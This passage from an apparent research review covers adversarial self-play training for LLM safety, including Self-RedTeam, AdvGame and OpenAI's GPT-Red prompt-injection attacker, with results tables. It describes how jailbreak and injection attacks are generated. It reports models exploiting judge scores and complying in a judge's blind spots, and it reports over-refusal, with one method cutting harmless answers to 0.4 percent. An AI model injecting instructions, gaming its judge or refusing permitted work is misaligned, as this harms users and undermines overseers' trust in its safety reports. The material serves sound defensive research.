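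Refusals can earn a nonzero reward, as long as they always earn more than unsafe answers. With the rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses, this holds only if the harm term is larger than the refusal term. If the two were equal, a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless would earn zero, the same as a refusal.

Step 3 relies on a defender that always refuses, which causes a larger problem. To fit the theorem to their training, the team restricts the game to defenders that don't refuse harmless requests. This excludes the always-refusing defender, but the team says that the proof carries over unchanged. The proof would still work with a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers all others safely, if the model can represent one. Such a defender has to recognize a harmful request in any disguise, which is the ability the training is supposed to produce.

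The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the proof only shows that the average reward for each prompt is at least zero. A defender that answered a prompt harmfully 40 percent of the time and usefully 60 percent of the time would meet this condition, with an average reward of 0.2. At equilibrium, nothing would push it to improve on a prompt that the attacker never sends.

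In practice, training doesn't reach the equilibrium the theorem describes. The defender eventually gave harmless answers to nearly 100 percent of its own attacker's prompts. But the largest trained model, with 14 billion parameters, still gave harmful answers to 37.2 percent of the attack prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection.

### Training one side or both

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. They ran both with and without a supplement of ordinary conversations, which preserves the model's general quality. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model:

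| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

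The harmless requests in the fourth column are phrased to look like attacks. Self-play made the model clearly more resistant to attacks, but also slightly more likely to refuse these harmless requests. WildJailbreak is a relatively easy test here because the seed prompts came from other parts of it. On a third collection, self-play with conversations did no better than its defender-only counterpart (10.6 against 10.4 percent).

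Training only the attacker led to the loss of diversity described in the first section. GPT-4o classified 86.3 percent of the attacks on a frozen defender as using the same tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks in self-play. A tactic that works against a frozen defender keeps earning reward, so reinforcement learning does not push the attacker to keep any others. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the tactic, and the attacker stops being rewarded for it.

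In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, arguing that any model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. They also object to the zero-sum reward, because the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. The attacker tries to make the defender comply on harmful seeds and decline on harmless ones, so making it produce gibberish doesn't count as a win.

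AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. The prompts and answers come from moving averages of the two models' recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. The team removed these features one at a time on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
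| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker kept fixed | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Separate scores for each answer | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Keeping the attacker fixed hurt AdvGame the least, so its advantage depended mostly on how it judged answers and generated its data, and less on having an opponent that learns. The importance of the moving average fits the theory of moving targets, in which training on a longer history dampens cycles.

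The comparison with Self-RedTeam is less informative because the compute budgets were different. AdvGame could use up to 768 GPU-hours per run, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took 8 to 16 on the same kind of chip. AdvGame's judge was also several times larger.

### Scoring attacks by the defender's own preferences

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, do without a judge during training. They start from prompts with two answers that people have already ranked for harmlessness. The attacker writes eight new versions of each prompt, and each version gets a score:

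```
score  =       log( defender's probability of the rejected answer
                    / defender's probability of the preferred answer )
         −  α · ( the same quantity for the reference model )
```

Suppose a rewritten prompt makes the defender twice as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one, and the reference model four times as likely to do so. The score is 0.42 when α is 0.2. It falls to −0.69 when α is 1, because the defender does better than the reference model on this prompt.

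The attacker trains to write prompts like the highest-scoring one, and the defender trains to give the preferred answer to that prompt. People's rankings determine which answers are wrong, and the defender's probabilities show where it is most wrong. In Stackelberg Self-Annotation, by contrast, the model's estimates also supply the labels.

However, the rankings were for the original prompts. If a rewritten prompt asks for something different, the rejected answer might be the better one, just as a copied label can be wrong for a perturbed image. The training procedure doesn't check that the rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both do.

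On Mistral-7B, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 56.3 percent of the time before training and 11.3 percent afterwards. The success rate after training was 31.3 percent with a fixed attacker, and 22.5 percent with an external reward model in place of the defender's probabilities. So letting the attacker learn made a large difference here, unlike in AdvGame. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate began at 7.5 percent and ended between 6.3 and 7.5 percent with every method.

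The evidence for setting α to 0.2 is weaker. GPT-4o chose the trained Mistral's answers over the original's 83.3 percent of the time with α at 0.2, but only 71.7 percent with α at 0.1 or 0.4. Wang and colleagues tested this on 60 prompts, so the standard error is 5 or 6 percentage points and the higher result at 0.2 may be partly luck.

### Over-refusal as runaway caution

Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests, which make up half of its seed prompts, because a defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones and leaves the rest unchanged, so the defender also trains on plain requests.

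This safeguard's effect varies by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version without private reasoning answered 52.8 percent of the disguised harmless requests, while the full system answered 93.6 percent. Liu and colleagues credit the private reasoning, but the full system also trains on ordinary conversations. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, private reasoning alone raised the figure from 94.8 to 95.5 percent, and adding the conversations raised it to 96.9 percent.

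When Paulus and colleagues used the published code to train the same Llama model with Self-RedTeam, the resulting model answered 72.8 percent of such requests. Its general quality also fell sharply, possibly because their run left out the ordinary conversations. Their own AdvGame model answered even fewer, 69.9 percent, although it answered more of the plainly worded harmless requests than the original model did. Training on harmless prompts can therefore prevent blanket refusal while still leaving a defender prone to refusing harmless requests that resemble attacks.

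The failure can be much worse without this kind of counterweight. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, latent adversarial training cut the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues include no harmless requests in their game, and they report that Mistral's false refusals rose from 20.0 to 40.9 percent. They describe the test as 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, but almost all the rates they report for it are whole multiples of 1/450, not 1/250. XSTest has 450 prompts, 200 of them harmful. If the rates cover all 450, a perfect model would refuse 44.4 percent, and much of the increase could be correct refusals.

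### When the judge shares the defender's blind spots

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both treat the judge's verdict as the truth. Random mistakes by the judge weaken the training signal, but consistent mistakes can reverse it. Suppose the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmful request, and the answers to it, for harmless. The defender then earns 1.5 for complying and 0.5 for refusing (see the reward table above), so it learns to comply.

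The attacker loses 1.5 each time this happens, so it learns to send other prompts. The game then produces fewer cases in the blind spot over time, and the reward curves don't show the problem. The theorem still holds at equilibrium because it guarantees only answers that the judge rates as safe.

This risk is probably higher when the judge and the defender are related, since similar training can produce similar errors. AdvGame judged each defender with a larger model from the same family, Qwen or Llama. The test with separate scores also shows that a judge's approval can be misleading. The model trained with separate scores ended up less safe than the one trained with comparisons, even though its rewards looked better during training. The two kinds of reward aren't directly comparable, but Paulus and colleagues suspect that the players had learned to exploit the scores.

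Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that their gains are real:

- Replacing the judge, WildGuard, with another called Qwen3Guard improved 8 of 11 safety measures.
- The model also resisted attacks better when other judges, including GPT-4o, scored the results.
- It improved on benchmarks whose prompts carry predefined labels.

The first two make it unlikely that the defender merely learned one judge's quirks, but they don't rule out blind spots that all the judges share. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the labels mark only which prompts are harmful, and a classifier still has to decide whether each answer is a refusal. People could check for blind spots by labelling a random sample of the exchanges that the judge passed, once early in training and once at the end. A rise in the share of harmful exchanges would mean that training was pushing the defender toward answers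 that the judge wrongly passes.

### GPT-Red: self-play at production scale

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. It concentrates on *prompt injection*, in which text from an untrusted source tries to override the instructions of an AI system's user or developer. Each round of training works as follows:

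1. A program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, tries out drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks give GPT-Red no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
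5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both models then update.

Because the defender has to finish its original task, it can't win by refusing. In many tasks, a program can check whether the defender broke a rule, so training depends less on a judge model. But the attackers often found cases where an ambiguous rule led the program to mark a reasonable answer as a failure.

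In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. They don't give figures, but this conflicts with the Self-RedTeam result, in which one learning defender was enough to keep attacks diverse. Training length may explain the difference, since Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 steps. A collapse could also take longer to appear when the defender keeps learning to block old tactics.

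OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. The team demonstrated this with nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Because the defenders weren't learning, the variety of attacks must have come from the differences between defenders, which makes this a separate remedy from having one defender adapt.

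Self-play can also cycle, with each side losing its ability to handle earlier opponents. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models throughout a smaller run and tested attackers from every stage against defenders from every stage. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. The defender's resistance to other attacks also rose fairly steadily. This is the clearest evidence against cycling in any of these systems, although it covers only one type of task.

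In the same smaller setting, defenders trained by self-play improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers. Most of the benchmarks used for this comparison contain attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers, which probably favours defenders trained against similar attackers.

### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and against people

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, therefore wasn't one of the defenders in the game. Self-play had made GPT-Red a strong attacker, but it was no longer learning when it attacked GPT-5.6.

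The results depend heavily on where the attacks came from:

| Source of the attacks | Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red | New attacks on scenarios from a 2025 contest | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Mostly GPT-Red | Its strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| People | Attacks that contestants wrote in 2025, run again | None succeed |
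| OpenAI's internal red-teaming | Long conversations that try to extract harmful help | About the same as GPT-5.5 |

The first two rows mainly show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the attacker it trained against. The third row reports a harder test, because OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Some failures on that test may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring perfectly.

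The result against people is encouraging but limited, because the contestants wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't adjust them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds. Adjusting matters a great deal. In a replica of the contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and people in 13 percent. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try out drafts first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. A low failure rate against GPT-Red is not evidence that a model would resist those attacks.

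OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a related improvement on known injections into search results and function calls. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3 percent of them, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7 percent, and the main version of GPT-5.6 resisted 91.0 percent. But these models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its documents differ on which). The size of GPT-Red's contribution is uncertain without a comparison to a version of GPT-5.6 trained with none of its attacks. OpenAI also says the training didn't make the model refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures.

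The last row of the table suggests that the benefit doesn't extend far beyond the kind of attack used in training. GPT-Red had been exposed to fewer conversations of the type in that row, and GPT-5.6 was no better at resisting them than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), updated in August, reports the same result for the revised versions of the model.
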